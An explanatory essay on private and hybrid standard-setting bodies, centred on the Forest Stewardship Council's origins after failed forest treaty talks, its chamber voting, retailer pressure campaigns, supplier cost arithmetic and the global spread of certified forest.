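# Private and Hybrid Standard-Setters, from Forest Certification to Carbon Offsets and Frontier AI

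## Private standard-setters and the regime complexes they work in

A private standard-setter is an organisation outside government that writes rules for how companies should behave and lets those that comply advertise the fact, usually with a label. Since the early 1990s such organisations have written rules for logging, palm oil, fishing, coffee and carbon credits, often because governments had failed to agree on a treaty or had agreed on a weak one. Companies do not have to take part, and those that do usually want a contract with a retailer that insists on the label, relief from a protest campaign, or a way to head off a stricter law. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are now interested in this approach. News reports in September 2026 described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body of their own.

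The word "standard" also covers technical agreements, such as the size of a shipping container. Firms largely follow these without enforcement, since a firm that departs from the common size mostly hurts itself. By contrast, a firm that ignores a rule against logging near streams saves money while other people bear the damage, and every firm faces the same temptation. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Strengthening International Regulation through Transnational New Governance*, use the term regulatory standard-setting for voluntary rules in situations of this kind. In their account, it can involve every task of an ordinary regulator, from writing rules and monitoring firms to judging compliance and imposing sanctions. A private body has no power to make law, so it uses labels, audits and accreditation instead.

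### Regime complexes

Private rules operate alongside treaties, UN agencies, development-bank funds and national laws, and no single body decides which take precedence. Political scientists call such a set a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, developed the idea from a dispute over who owns plant genes, and defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They found five international sets of rules: a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, agreements under the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of crop research centres with large seed collections, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. For some years these rules conflicted over whether wild plant genes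 were the common heritage of humanity or the property of the state where the plant grew.

Nobody had the authority to decide which rule took precedence. In such a setting, Raustiala and Victor expect governments to take their case to whichever forum suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. They also expect negotiators to obscure contradictions with broad wording and leave the hard questions to those who implement the rules.

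Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, applied the concept of a regime complex to global warming. Their 2010 draft lists the parts: the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and its Kyoto Protocol, clubs of large economies such as the G20, bilateral deals, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, World Bank funds, and emission limits in California and the north-eastern United States. The draft places regime complexes in the middle of a scale that runs from one hierarchical institution to many institutions with few or no links. Keohane and Victor expect a single institution only where nearly all the most powerful states want much the same thing, which is not the case on climate. A regime complex has the advantage that its parts can adapt as knowledge and interests change. Even so, they saw little reason to hope that it would cut emissions fast enough to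 hold warming to two degrees.

Private rules barely figure in that account, but Green and Auld (2016), in *Unbundling the Regime Complex*, argue that no picture of a regime complex is accurate without them. In forests, private rules roughly take the place of a treaty. Bernstein and Cashore, in *Non-state Global Governance*, describe repeated failed attempts at a binding forest convention, and report that prominent non-governmental organisations (NGOs) withdrew their support because they feared a convention would be worse than no treaty. Governments still had narrower instruments, including a 1983 agreement on tropical timber. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups and timber buyers helped to found after treaty talks failed in 1992, filled part of the gap. In the climate complex, private rules instead grew up around a treaty. Green (2013), in *Order out of Chaos*,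 examined the private standards for measuring and managing greenhouse gases that operated in at least two countries. She found that 79 percent recognised rules made under the Kyoto Protocol, and that 73 percent dated from 2005 to 2009, after the Protocol had taken force.

Green's explanation is partly commercial. A private body that accepts the Kyoto rules can distinguish itself from its rivals and spare its users the cost of changing methods later. Her measure of recognition is generous, since it counts any mention of another standard in a body's technical documents. The 79 percent therefore shows that most private carbon bodies knew and referred to the treaty's rules, but not how closely they followed them.

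### From forest to shop

In *Emerging Private Governance*, Auld (2012) identifies four parts shared by certification programmes for wood (such as the FSC), fish and coffee: a label, inspections that independent auditors usually take over in time, a governing structure, and standards with rules for tracking a product to the final buyer.

The plank comes from a forest whose owner wants to sell to a retailer that asks for certified wood. The FSC, as the standard-setter, writes the rules and owns the label. Its general principles apply everywhere, and national and regional standards turn them into concrete criteria (Meidinger 2001, *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*). For example, a principle that managers must conserve water resources might become a minimum width for the strip of trees that loggers leave along a stream.

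Forest owners hire auditors, known in forestry as certification bodies, to inspect their forests against the FSC's criteria. If the forest passes, the auditor issues a certificate. It must then keep monitoring the forest, and it can revoke the certificate if management falls below the standard. Meidinger likens these auditors to the administrative law judges who apply agency rules to particular cases in the United States. The most striking difference, as he points out, is that the firm under inspection generally pays the auditor.

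Under accreditation, another body approves and supervises the auditors and can suspend any whose work is poor. The FSC writes the rules that FSC auditors apply, and it also set up the company that accredits them, Assurance Services International.

A forest certificate covers only the land. The sawmill that receives the logs probably also cuts wood from uncertified forests, and nobody can tell the sawn planks apart by looking. Chain of custody is the system of records and procedures that links a labelled product back to certified material through every company that owns it. The sawmill needs its own chain-of-custody certificate and audit, and so does the importer or furniture maker that buys from it, but a shop that sells the finished, labelled plank to the public does not. If a company that needs a certificate lacks one, the wood loses its certified status for every later owner.

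A mill can keep certified logs separate, or it can mix them with other logs and keep accounts, selling as certified only as much as its purchases of certified wood allow. The FSC therefore has more than one label. "FSC 100%" means that all the wood came from certified forests. "FSC Mix" allows a combination with recycled material and with "controlled" wood, which companies must screen for illegal logging and a few other abuses. Under the accounting method, a plank with a Mix label may contain no wood from a certified forest, although the mill bought a matching amount of certified wood.

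A shopper who trusts the label is therefore relying on the auditor, the mill and the people who wrote the standard. The auditor may have judged the forest correctly while a careless mill mixed up its stock, or every record may be in order while the standard requires too little of the forest owner.

Other programmes leave out some of these parts or handle them differently. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American Forest & Paper Association created as a rival to the FSC, at first relied on a firm's own commitment to meet the standard. By the time Meidinger wrote, it had added optional outside audits. The Global Reporting Initiative mainly writes standards for company sustainability reports and does not certify that anyone has followed them. Standards also differ in content. FSC rules concern what happens in the forest, whereas ISO 14001, from the International Organization for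 Standardization (ISO), concerns how a firm manages its environmental affairs. Under ISO 14001 a firm may set its own targets if it has procedures for planning, monitoring and correcting its work, so two factories with very different levels of pollution can hold the same certificate.

Any programme's rules also have a limited scope, which Auld describes as a trade-off. A body that concentrates on one sector builds expertise in it, but problems that cross sectors fall outside its remit. A forest standard applies to loggers who want a certificate but not to neighbouring farmers, even though farming drives much of the damage to forests. Private schemes can follow a product across national borders more easily than governments can, but they divide regulation by product, such as wood, coffee and fish.

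### The governance triangle

This anatomy does not show who decides what goes into the rules. Abbott and Snidal sort schemes with a diagram they call the governance triangle. Its three corners belong to states (including the international organisations they form), firms and NGOs, and a scheme's place depends on which of these actors run it. The triangle in *International Regulation without International Government* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) has seven zones. One type of actor dominates in each of the three corner zones, two share control in each of the three zones along the sides, and all three have a large part in the middle zone.

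| Scheme | Subject | Who runs it | Place on the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | Conduct of multinational companies | Governments, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | State corner |
| Responsible Care | Safety and environmental practice in the chemical industry | Chemical industry associations | Firm corner |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative, as of 2001 | Forestry in the United States | A forest and paper industry association | Firm corner |
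| ISO 14001 | Environmental management in any firm | National standards bodies, some private and some governmental, with many industry experts on the committees | Between firms and states |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Forestry worldwide | Members with economic, environmental and social interests | Between firms and NGOs |
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative | Disclosure of oil, gas and mining revenues | Governments, companies and NGOs | Middle |

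Abbott and Snidal themselves put the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative in the middle zone. The other placements are based on who governs each scheme, though ISO 14001 could reasonably go closer to the firm corner because many of its experts come from business. No scheme in the table sits in the NGO corner. An NGO can write a code alone, but the code has no effect until firms accept it, and firms that accept a code tend to want a say in it.

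A scheme's position matters in practice because it affects who votes. In the FSC's general assembly, economic, environmental and social interests have equal weight, and within each group, members from richer northern countries and poorer southern ones have equal voting power. Timber companies therefore cannot pass a decision alone. An industry association that runs a scheme generally uses its ordinary procedures, and nobody outside the industry needs to agree.

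Placing a scheme at a single point on a diagram leaves out a good deal, however. One group may write a standard while another monitors it, and Abbott and Snidal acknowledge that this range of activities makes a scheme hard to summarise. Organisations in different corners of the diagram also draw on each other's texts. The Marine Stewardship Council, which runs a label for wild-caught fish, based part of its standard on the FAO's voluntary code of conduct. The FAO later used the Council's standard as a partial model for its own guidelines on fish labels.

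### Delegated and entrepreneurial authority

Green's 2014 book, *Rethinking Private Authority*, distinguishes two ways in which a private body can come to make rules for others. One is delegated authority, in which states give a private body a defined task and can take it back. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, for example, projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting emissions. Governments designed the system and handed the checking of projects to private auditing firms.

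A private body has entrepreneurial authority when it writes rules without a state having asked it to, and then has to persuade others to use them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is an example. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of companies, wrote it as a method for firms to calculate their own emissions. *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*, a study of the Protocol as a case of private rule-making, concluded that private actors would continue to play a key role in environmental governance. The FSC's authority is also entrepreneurial, since it depends on retailers and forest owners who could leave.

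An auditor with delegated authority must satisfy the governments that appointed it. An entrepreneurial body must satisfy both the companies that adopt its rules and the NGOs and buyers whose approval makes adoption worthwhile. Firms may leave for a less demanding rival if the rules are too strict, but NGOs and buyers stop valuing the label if the rules are too weak.

A common explanation of entrepreneurial authority is that private bodies fill gaps that governments leave. The failed forest treaty fits this explanation well. Green's *Blurred Lines* examined when states recognise private carbon rules and found that this explanation does not hold at the domestic level. States were most likely to interact with private rules where many NGOs were active within their borders, and private rules largely complemented public ones. A gap in international law may therefore help explain why a private body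 appears without predicting which governments will later use its rules.

### What "hybrid" covers

A standard-setter is hybrid if states share in its control, funding or enforcement. ISO and the Clean Development Mechanism both qualify, though they have little else in common. ISO is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva with members from about 165 countries, and it cannot compel anyone to adopt its standards. According to Coglianese's *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, some national members are part of their government, while the American one, the American National Standards Institute, is a private organisation in which federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency also have representatives.

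By contrast, a treaty created the Clean Development Mechanism. The treaty's member states elected the board that registered projects and issued credits, while private developers proposed the projects and private auditors checked them. The mechanism was a public counterpart to crediting programmes such as Verra and Gold Standard, which issue credits for a voluntary market. Governments could refuse a credit under the mechanism, whereas in ISO they are some of many participants. Hybrid bodies can therefore differ in how much power they give governments. A government can also influence a body it has never joined, through the support and endorsement that Abbott and Snidal call orchestration.

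### Credibility, control and the response of states

The same three questions apply to a forest label, a carbon credit or a safety standard for AI. The first is whether the scheme is credible, meaning that its certificates are accurate and that it changes how firms behave. Good design does not guarantee credibility. Coglianese reviewed ISO 14001, forest certification and the LEED standard for energy-efficient buildings, and found modest participation and rather small environmental effects in all three.

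The second question is who controls the standard-setter. Control depends partly on formal votes, but also on who funds it, how auditors are chosen and how easily a dissatisfied firm can move to a competitor.

The third is how states responded to certification. Meidinger's survey of American law shows that governments can require certification, promote it, write the same or similar standards into their own rules, or treat certified firms more leniently. They can also regulate certification programmes directly, and national and international trade law can constrain the programmes.

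## How the Forest Stewardship Council came out of a failed forest treaty

The plan for a private forest label already had a name, a draft rulebook and a board when governments met at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The FSC's official account, *Our History*, nevertheless traces its founding to the governments' failure to agree at the summit on stopping deforestation.

### Why Rio produced no forest convention

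The proposal for a forest treaty came from rich countries. At the G7's 1990 Houston summit, US President George Bush resisted action on carbon dioxide emissions. According to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention*, he protected his green reputation by securing a call for a tropical forest convention by 1992. Malaysia, supported by India and several other developing countries, opposed the idea at the first preparatory meeting for Rio that August.

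Their first objection was about sovereignty. Forests stand on national territory, unlike the atmosphere or the high seas, and a binding convention would have given outsiders a say over logging and land clearance. Ting Wen Lian, Malaysia's representative to the FAO, led the opposition. In the interview *It really riles me to see developing countries pushed into a corner* (India Environment Portal, 1992), she accused Bush of using forests to distract from American energy policy.

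The second dispute was over money and technology. A country that keeps its forest standing loses timber income and farmland, while much of the benefit, such as stored carbon, goes to the rest of the world. According to Humphreys (1994), tropical forest countries sought a bargain in which they would accept some conservation measures in return for funds and technology from the North. Humphreys also describes the two sides as defining the problem differently, with the North stressing the global side of forest loss and the South its own environmental and development problems.

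The dispute was still unresolved when delegates reached Rio. One draft passage contained two rival phrases in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that negotiators have not settled. One was "appropriate international cooperation" and the other was "appropriate legal instrument", which most developing countries took to mean a convention, as India Environment Portal's *The offending paragraph.... and how it got modified* explains.

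Governments finally adopted the Forest Principles, which are not legally binding. The Principles call for sustainable management of every type of forest, international finance to help developing countries achieve it, and an end to unilateral timber bans that conflict with international obligations. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that most participants agreed the forest texts had achieved little for the time and energy put into them.

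Davenport (2005), in *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations*, disputes the many accounts that blame Malaysia and its allies for putting sovereignty above everything else. She examines the role of the United States, which had been the first state to propose a convention. Lipschutz (2000), in *Why Is There No International Forestry Law?*, finds the main obstacle in domestic politics. States had long managed forests for timber, and the producers who benefited had far more influence than the scattered public that gains from clean water or stored carbon. Northern countries had timber lobbies too, so a strong treaty would not necessarily have followed if Malaysia had dropped its opposition.

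### Plans for a label before Rio

The idea of certifying forests had already failed once in a smaller forum, the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), an intergovernmental body set up under the 1983 timber agreement. Timothy Synnott, a forester who became the FSC's executive director in 1994, describes this in *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (2005). In 1988 he helped the campaign group Friends of the Earth draft a proposal to the ITTO for a study of how to identify well-managed forests and label their wood. Britain submitted it in November 1989. Malaysia strongly opposed it, Indonesia and Cameroon sided with Malaysia, and the British delegation removed every mention of certification and labelling.

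Meanwhile, an ITTO survey had undermined the claims sellers were printing on their wood. It found that the member countries examined managed only about 200,000 hectares of tropical moist forest for sustained timber yield, an area it described as negligible.

Private groups then took up the idea. In 1990 Hubert Kwisthout, who ran the Ecological Trading Company, a small British timber business, proposed an independent agency to monitor forests. That November the Woodworkers Alliance for Rainforest Protection, a new North American group, endorsed his proposal and set up a working group on certification. In April 1991 seventeen people, only three of them from outside North America, met in San Francisco and discussed an umbrella body provisionally named the Forest Stewardship Council. That month the conservation group WWF-UK and the British home improvement chain B&Q agreed to fund Kwisthout's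 work.

The next meeting took place in Washington in March 1992, three months before Rio. Forty-three people from ten countries discussed draft statutes and standards and elected an interim board that included B&Q's Alan Knight. They also agreed to consult interested groups around the world before holding a founding assembly.

Synnott wrote several drafts of the standard, so he is not a neutral source. But his sequence of events matches the one in *"Private" Environmental Regulation, Human Rights, and Community* (Meidinger 1999), which relies partly on interviews with participants. That paper also traces the FSC to the woodworkers' group and to environmentalists' loss of faith in the ITTO.

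### Toronto, October 1993

The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, and WWF-UK initially funded the consultations. By September 1993 organisers had completed them in eleven countries, including Brazil, Ghana, Malaysia, Papua New Guinea and Sweden. Participants wanted one set of principles for tropical, temperate and boreal forests, with local standards under them. Covering all three also helped politically, because a label for tropical wood alone would have repeated the discrimination that Malaysia complained of.

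The interim board invited 134 people to the founding assembly in Toronto because it feared that an open meeting would favour those who could afford the journey. It spent its limited travel budget mainly on tropical NGOs. Even so, 79 of the invitees had addresses in the United States, Brazil, Canada or Britain. Timber companies and retailers attended alongside environmental and social groups, and six governments, including those of Malaysia and the United States, sent representatives.

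The meeting nearly broke down at once. Rettet den Regenwald, a rainforest campaign group from Hamburg, had circulated a paper in which it predicted that the FSC would fail and warned that it could give the timber industry a "green veneer". Many NGO delegates objected to sharing decisions with anyone who made money from timber, but their number shrank as delegates talked. Indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea did not oppose all logging in tropical forests, and some social NGOs came to accept that committed traders should have a voice. The remaining objectors, led by Simon Counsell, abstained from voting but stayed.

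The director of Britain's Timber Trade Federation predicted in 1991 that the proposed standard would only distract from the ITTO's work. In April 1992, Malaysia's minister for primary industries called the FSC discriminatory and undemocratic, though his government later sent people to Toronto. Governments could attend as observers of a kind, but they could not vote in the postal ballot that approved the FSC's statutes and principles in 1994, and they cannot become members.

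The assembly's most important vote was on whether the organisation would have members. On a lawyer's advice, the interim board had recommended a foundation without members, whose directors would choose their own successors. A foundation would have been cheaper to run and harder for one interest group to take over, but many participants refused to endorse a body in which they would have no further say. The board gave way, and a large majority voted for a membership association.

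### The three-chamber vote

As a membership association, the FSC was again at risk of a takeover, because an industry could enrol hundreds of companies. The founders therefore fixed each interest's share of the vote in advance, however many members it had.

At first there were two chambers, with economic members holding 25 percent of the voting weight and a combined social and environmental chamber holding 75 percent. Synnott considered the split arbitrary and expected members to even it out as they came to trust each other, which they did. The later system has three equal chambers, each split evenly between North and South, so each of the six voting groups controls one sixth of the vote.

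Suppose economic members want to allow more uncertified fibre in labelled paper. All of them vote in favour, and they win over some members of the other two chambers.

| Voting group | Weight (%) | Members in favour | Weight in favour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, North | 16.67 | All | 16.67 |
| Economic, South | 16.67 | All | 16.67 |
| Environmental, North | 16.67 | A quarter | 4.17 |
| Environmental, South | 16.67 | Half | 8.33 |
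| Social, North | 16.67 | Half | 8.33 |
| Social, South | 16.67 | Half | 8.33 |
| Total | 100 | | 62.5 |

The economic chamber has 33.3 percent of the voting weight, however many companies join it. With its allies it reaches 62.5 percent, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. Under the two-thirds rule, a united economic chamber needs half of the other two chambers' combined weight to pass a measure. The same rule protects business. If every environmental and social member voted for a measure and every economic member voted against it, the measure would only just reach two thirds, and a single defection would defeat it. Under the original weights, the combined social and environmental chamber could have outvoted business on its own with either threshold.

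The chambers vote on the statutes, the principles and the board, but the elected board settles many other questions after consultation. In 1997 it decided the dispute over fibre, after manufacturers had complained that they could not find enough certified wood. Its policy allowed labelled products to contain up to 75 percent recycled material, and up to 30 percent of the remaining new fibre could come from uncertified forests. A labelled product could therefore contain as little as 17.5 percent certified fibre (70 percent of the 25 percent that was new). Some members had feared that any figure below 100 would ruin the label's credibility. Industry got much of what it needed by persuading the board, without having to win a vote of the chambers.

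This form of government was slow and led to quarrels. Disagreements at the first general assembly in 1996 nearly wrecked the meeting. Consultants helping to design the Marine Stewardship Council, the fish label, saw this and recommended a structure without members.

### Austria's law and Austria's money

For several months after Toronto, the FSC had no staff, office or funds. A large part of its early money came from Austria, which Bartley (2004), in *Certified Globalization*, presents as a case of a government handing regulation over to a private body. In his account, Austria passed a law in 1992 restricting imports of tropical timber that did not meet conditions on forest management. Exporters challenged the law under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. Austria then rescinded it and gave about US$1.2 million to the FSC.

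Trade records support the outline but not every detail. The Austrian law took effect on 1 September 1992 and required sellers to label tropical wood as such. According to GATT minutes from that November, Austria told other governments that the label was neutral and that the law did not limit imports. A separate, voluntary quality mark was available for wood from sustainably managed forests. The compulsory label therefore applied to all tropical timber, even from well-managed forests, and to no temperate timber.

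The Philippines spoke against the law on behalf of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It argued that shoppers would read the label as a warning and switch to temperate wood, which Austria produced and exported. Austria replied that it had no tropical timber industry to protect and that it had set aside 200 million schillings for sustainable forestry in developing countries. Both sides quoted the new Forest Principles, Austria for their call for financial help and Brazil for their rejection of unilateral trade restrictions.

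No GATT panel ruled on the dispute. SUNS's *ASEAN Assail Austrian Eco-Labelling Laws* (1992) reported that ASEAN asked for other members' views and did not seek a formal remedy. Austria and the ASEAN countries continued to talk, and in April 1993 Austria notified GATT that it had abolished the compulsory label but kept the voluntary quality mark for timber (GATT 1993). Bartley's word "rescinded" is thus accurate for the compulsory label, which exporters attacked most, but not for the whole scheme. Synnott also recalls a 70 percent rise in import tariffs on tropical timber, which Austria later cancelled, but neither ASEAN's statement nor Austria's reply at the November meeting mentions one.

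According to Synnott, the Austrian parliament had approved a budget for the original scheme, and WWF-Austria persuaded the government to give part of it to the FSC. With the money assured, the FSC opened its head office in Oaxaca, Mexico, in August 1994. Its official history dates its legal creation to 1994, but Synnott places registration in October 1995, after Mexican law forced the FSC to redraft its statutes. His date is more convincing because he was running the office and explains the delay.

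Other governments, including the Netherlands and Switzerland, contributed, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund made grants for accrediting auditors. Meidinger reports that the FSC accepted government money only if it came without conditions that would affect its independence. The FSC was therefore partly government-funded, although its voting was private.

### How much the failed treaty explains

The FSC had an interim board before the Rio summit began, which rules out the simplest version of the official story, that the FSC was founded because the summit failed to produce a binding forest convention. Bartley argues more narrowly that WWF and other environmental groups made certification a core project mainly after that failure. This may be true of the scale of WWF's commitment, but WWF-UK had funded the idea fourteen months before Rio, and one of its staff, Francis Sullivan, drafted an outline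 of the FSC's charter in May 1991.

The ITTO's 1989 refusal to take up labelling fits the dates better than the failure at Rio. Synnott writes that supporters of certification concluded from the refusal that they would have to do the job themselves. Many of the same governments resisted both labelling in the ITTO and a convention at Rio, so the two failures had common causes. After Rio it was clear that no treaty was coming soon, and the trade dispute over Austria's law then showed how hard it would be for one country to act alone.

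Boycotts made the plan urgent. In 1988 the European Parliament called on member states to suspend timber imports from Sarawak, in Malaysian Borneo. The call failed, but it alarmed the tropical timber trade. The FSC's American branch describes the early FSC as an alternative to boycotts, which the FSC had come to see as counterproductive because they lowered the value of forest land. Synnott believes everyone at the San Francisco meeting wanted such an alternative, though he admits the minutes do not mention it. Traders wanted to keep selling tropical wood without destroying forests, and retailers needed a claim their customers would believe.

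Private certification also arose in the clothing industry. In *Certified Globalization*, Bartley describes how human rights groups turned to certifying factories after repeatedly failing to get labour standards into the core of trade agreements. His earlier article, *Certifying Forests and Factories* (2003), traces certification in both industries partly to campaigns that targeted companies. Clothing had no equivalent of the Rio forest talks, yet it acquired the same kind of scheme within a few years. In both industries, activists had failed to get what they wanted from governments and had turned their attention to well-known companies.

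The lack of a treaty alone would not have been enough to produce the FSC. Synnott recalls that sceptics kept asking why campaigners had picked on timber when certification showed no sign of spreading to mining or oil. Part of the answer is that the public bought wood in familiar shops. In 1987 Friends of the Earth published a guide that listed Harrods and B&Q among the companies contributing to the destruction of rainforests, and in 1991 B&Q was helping to pay for the plan that became the FSC.

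## How buyers make a voluntary standard bind

The FSC's influence over forest owners depended on shops and manufacturers refusing wood without its certificate. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, Cashore (2002) called this kind of rule-making non-state market-driven governance. *Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compared how the FSC competed with schemes backed by industry and landowners in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, Britain and Sweden.

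### Five conditions

*Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) lists five features of market-driven governance, adapted from Cashore's article. First, the state does not use its sovereign power to make anyone follow the rules. Governments can still take part as landowners. In 1999, Britain's Forestry Commission, a government department, won certification for all 800,000 hectares of its public forest.

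The scheme also needs lasting procedures that let a wide range of groups take part and revise the rules as they learn. The FSC's three chambers meet this condition, but a retailer's own buying code does not. The rules must concern environmental or social problems, which leaves out technical standards such as container sizes. The scheme needs support from producers and consumers along the supply chain, who weigh the costs and benefits of joining. Finally, someone must verify compliance, as the FSC's auditors do.

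Ordinary self-regulation lacks some of these features. A literature review by the Pacific Institute (2013), an American research organisation, quotes a definition of self-regulation as the regulation of organisations "by themselves". One example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose rules the industry would still control if it hired outside auditors. The distinction is partly one of degree, since timber companies hold a third of the FSC's votes.

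Public procurement resembles market-driven governance in that a ministry that insists on certified paper is a buyer, but state law governs how public bodies buy and limits the conditions they may set. According to *States as Market Participants in the US and the EU* (2013), a study from the Swedish policy institute SIEPS, EU procurement rules mainly serve the single market and competitiveness, so how far public bodies can use them for environmental aims is uncertain. A retailer has more freedom and can require one label and drop every supplier that lacks it.

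### From the shop door to the forest

Campaigners who could not picket thousands of logging sites in dozens of countries could picket the shops that sold the timber. In the spring of 1991, local rainforest groups in Britain dressed as loggers and began staging mock chainsaw massacres outside do-it-yourself (DIY) and furniture stores. *Partners in Time?* (Murphy and Bendell, 1999) describes what followed. On one weekend that November, Friends of the Earth groups held more than 100 demonstrations, at least 25 of them outside B&Q stores. Customers wrote letters and asked store managers where the timber came from. In December, Friends of the Earth announced that B&Q and two rival chains, Texas Homecare and Homebase, had promised to stop selling environmentally damaging rainforest timber.

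The protests were only one cause. B&Q's own timeline shows that it asked suppliers to identify all their timber sources in 1990, before the chainsaw protests. Alan Knight, who ran its environmental work, told the trade magazine TTJ that the company acted because it did not know where much of its wood came from, and that some of the sources proved unsound once traced. The protests may have influenced the rest of the trade more. Ten companies signed up to a WWF-UK target at a seminar in December 1991, a few weeks after the demonstrations.

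These companies formed the 1995 Group. Members promised to phase out, by 1995, all wood from forests that were not well managed. They had to give WWF-UK a written plan and report on progress every six months. To keep this promise, a retailer needed proof from its suppliers, who needed it from the sawmill, which needed it from the forest manager. There was no agreed definition of a well-managed forest, and no trusted way to check one, until the FSC supplied both.

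By the end of 1995 the group had 47 members, which accounted for about a quarter of British wood consumption. Many had missed the target, and WWF-UK set a new one for 2000. TTJ reported that by the group's tenth anniversary in 2001, a fifth of the timber sold in Britain came from FSC-certified forests. B&Q had announced in 1995 that all its timber must be FSC certified by 1999. In February 2011 it claimed that all its timber came from proven responsible sources, a looser test than FSC certification, according to DIY Week's *B&Q is first to buy 100% responsibly-sourced wood* (2011).

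In the United States, campaigners chose a larger target, Home Depot, which sold close to 10 percent of the world's lumber by the estimate in BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999). The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood* records demonstrations at 75 of its 713 stores on 14 October 1998. In New York, three protesters locked themselves to the merchandise. The following May, a shareholder resolution to phase out wood from old-growth forests won 11 percent of the vote, according to *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* (2004) by Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm that was one of the filers.

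In August 1999 Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised that the company would stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and would prefer certified wood, but he did not name the FSC. Home Depot's main rival, Lowe's, named the FSC in its own policy a year later, according to BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies* (2000).

Home Depot's strongest influence came from deciding who could sell to it. Trillium Asset Management credits it with brokering six months of talks between Chilean logging companies and American environmental groups. The companies agreed to stop cutting native forest and to certify their plantations under FSC rules. An environmental campaigner said the companies had to raise their standards to keep selling to the American market.

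Home Depot's later purchasing was less demanding. Its *Sustainable Forestry Report* (2024), based on a survey of more than 1,500 suppliers, states that about 61.6 percent of the company's wood had some form of outside certification. It also states that 12.3 percent came from FSC-certified forests, but the company sold only 4.2 percent as FSC certified. Home Depot requires FSC certification for wood from the Amazon and Congo basins, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. This rule affects little of its trade because nearly 80 percent of its wood comes from North America, where it prefers certified wood but does not require a particular label.

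Home Depot wrote that report after 64.66 percent of shareholder votes backed an assessment of how the company could speed up its work against deforestation, according to PRI, a network of investors. *On Forests, Home Depot Fails to Meet the Moment*, by the American environmental group NRDC, judged that the new policy went in the opposite direction.

### The supplier's decision

Whether a forest manager responds to these demands depends largely on arithmetic. Averaged over each cubic metre the forest produces, the gain from certification is:

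gain = (share sold as certified × price premium) − audit cost − compliance cost

The audit cost is the yearly bill for inspections and paperwork divided by yearly output. The compliance cost covers work in the forest itself, such as leaving trees standing beside streams, training crews or mapping rare species. The share of wood sold as certified matters because the manager pays to certify the whole forest but earns a premium only on that share. The following figures are invented to show how this works.

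| | Large temperate producer | Small tropical producer |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year (m³) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Audit bill per year | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Audit cost per m³ | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| Compliance cost per m³ | $0.30 | $12.00 |
| Premium per m³ sold as certified | $1.00 | $40.00 |
| Share of output sold as certified | 50% | 30% |
| Premium averaged over all output | $0.50 | $12.00 |
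| Gain or loss per m³ | +$0.10 | −$4.00 |
| Gain or loss per year | +$100,000 | −$40,000 |

The tropical producer loses money although its premium is forty times as high. Its audit bill is smaller, but it is spread over far less wood. The producer would have to sell 40 percent of its output as certified to break even, which can be difficult when its forest has many species and foreign importers want only a few of them. It also pays more to comply because it has to draw up maps, inventories and plans that a large company in a well-regulated country usually already has.

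Without a premium, certification would cost the large producer $400,000 a year, but it may still join. Suppose a retailer buys a fifth of its wood and will leave if the forest stays uncertified, and the next-best customer would pay $5 less per cubic metre. Losing the retailer would cost $1 million a year, so the producer saves $600,000 a year by certifying. A small producer that sells to local sawmills faces no such threat and has only the premium to consider.

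Buyers can change the result by paying some of the cost. CIFOR, an international forestry research centre, followed groups of small timber growers that sought certification. In the most successful case, a trading company paid for certification and guaranteed the growers a higher price. If a buyer likewise paid the $40,000 audit bill for the tropical producer above, the producer would break even at its existing 30 percent share.

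### Where the certified forests are

FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the certified area at 171.4 million hectares.

| Region | Certified area (million hectares) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 66.2 | 38.6 |
| North America | 60.3 | 35.2 |
| Latin America | 19.9 | 11.6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Africa | 11.2 | 6.5 |

Only 13.5 million hectares of FSC-certified forest, about 8 percent of the total, are tropical, although alarm over tropical logging led to the scheme. Based on the report's figures for total forest, FSC certification covers about 9 percent of forests in North America but only around 2 percent in Africa, Latin America or Asia-Pacific.

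The average certificate covers about 100,000 hectares. Small or lightly logged forests hold 606 of the 1,678 forest certificates, and their number grew by 21 percent in 2025, but they cover little land. In Latin America they cover about 300,000 hectares, or 1.5 percent of the region's certified area.

The FSC's rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), has an even larger share of its certified area in one rich region. PEFC (2026) reports 161 million hectares in North America, 54 percent of its total, and 5.6 million in Africa. The concentration in the North is therefore not unique to the FSC's rules.

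Asia-Pacific has 8 percent of the FSC's certified forest area but 57 percent of its chain-of-custody certificates, which are for companies that process and trade wood. Many of these certificates probably belong to factories that make furniture, paper or plywood for export to buyers who ask for the label.

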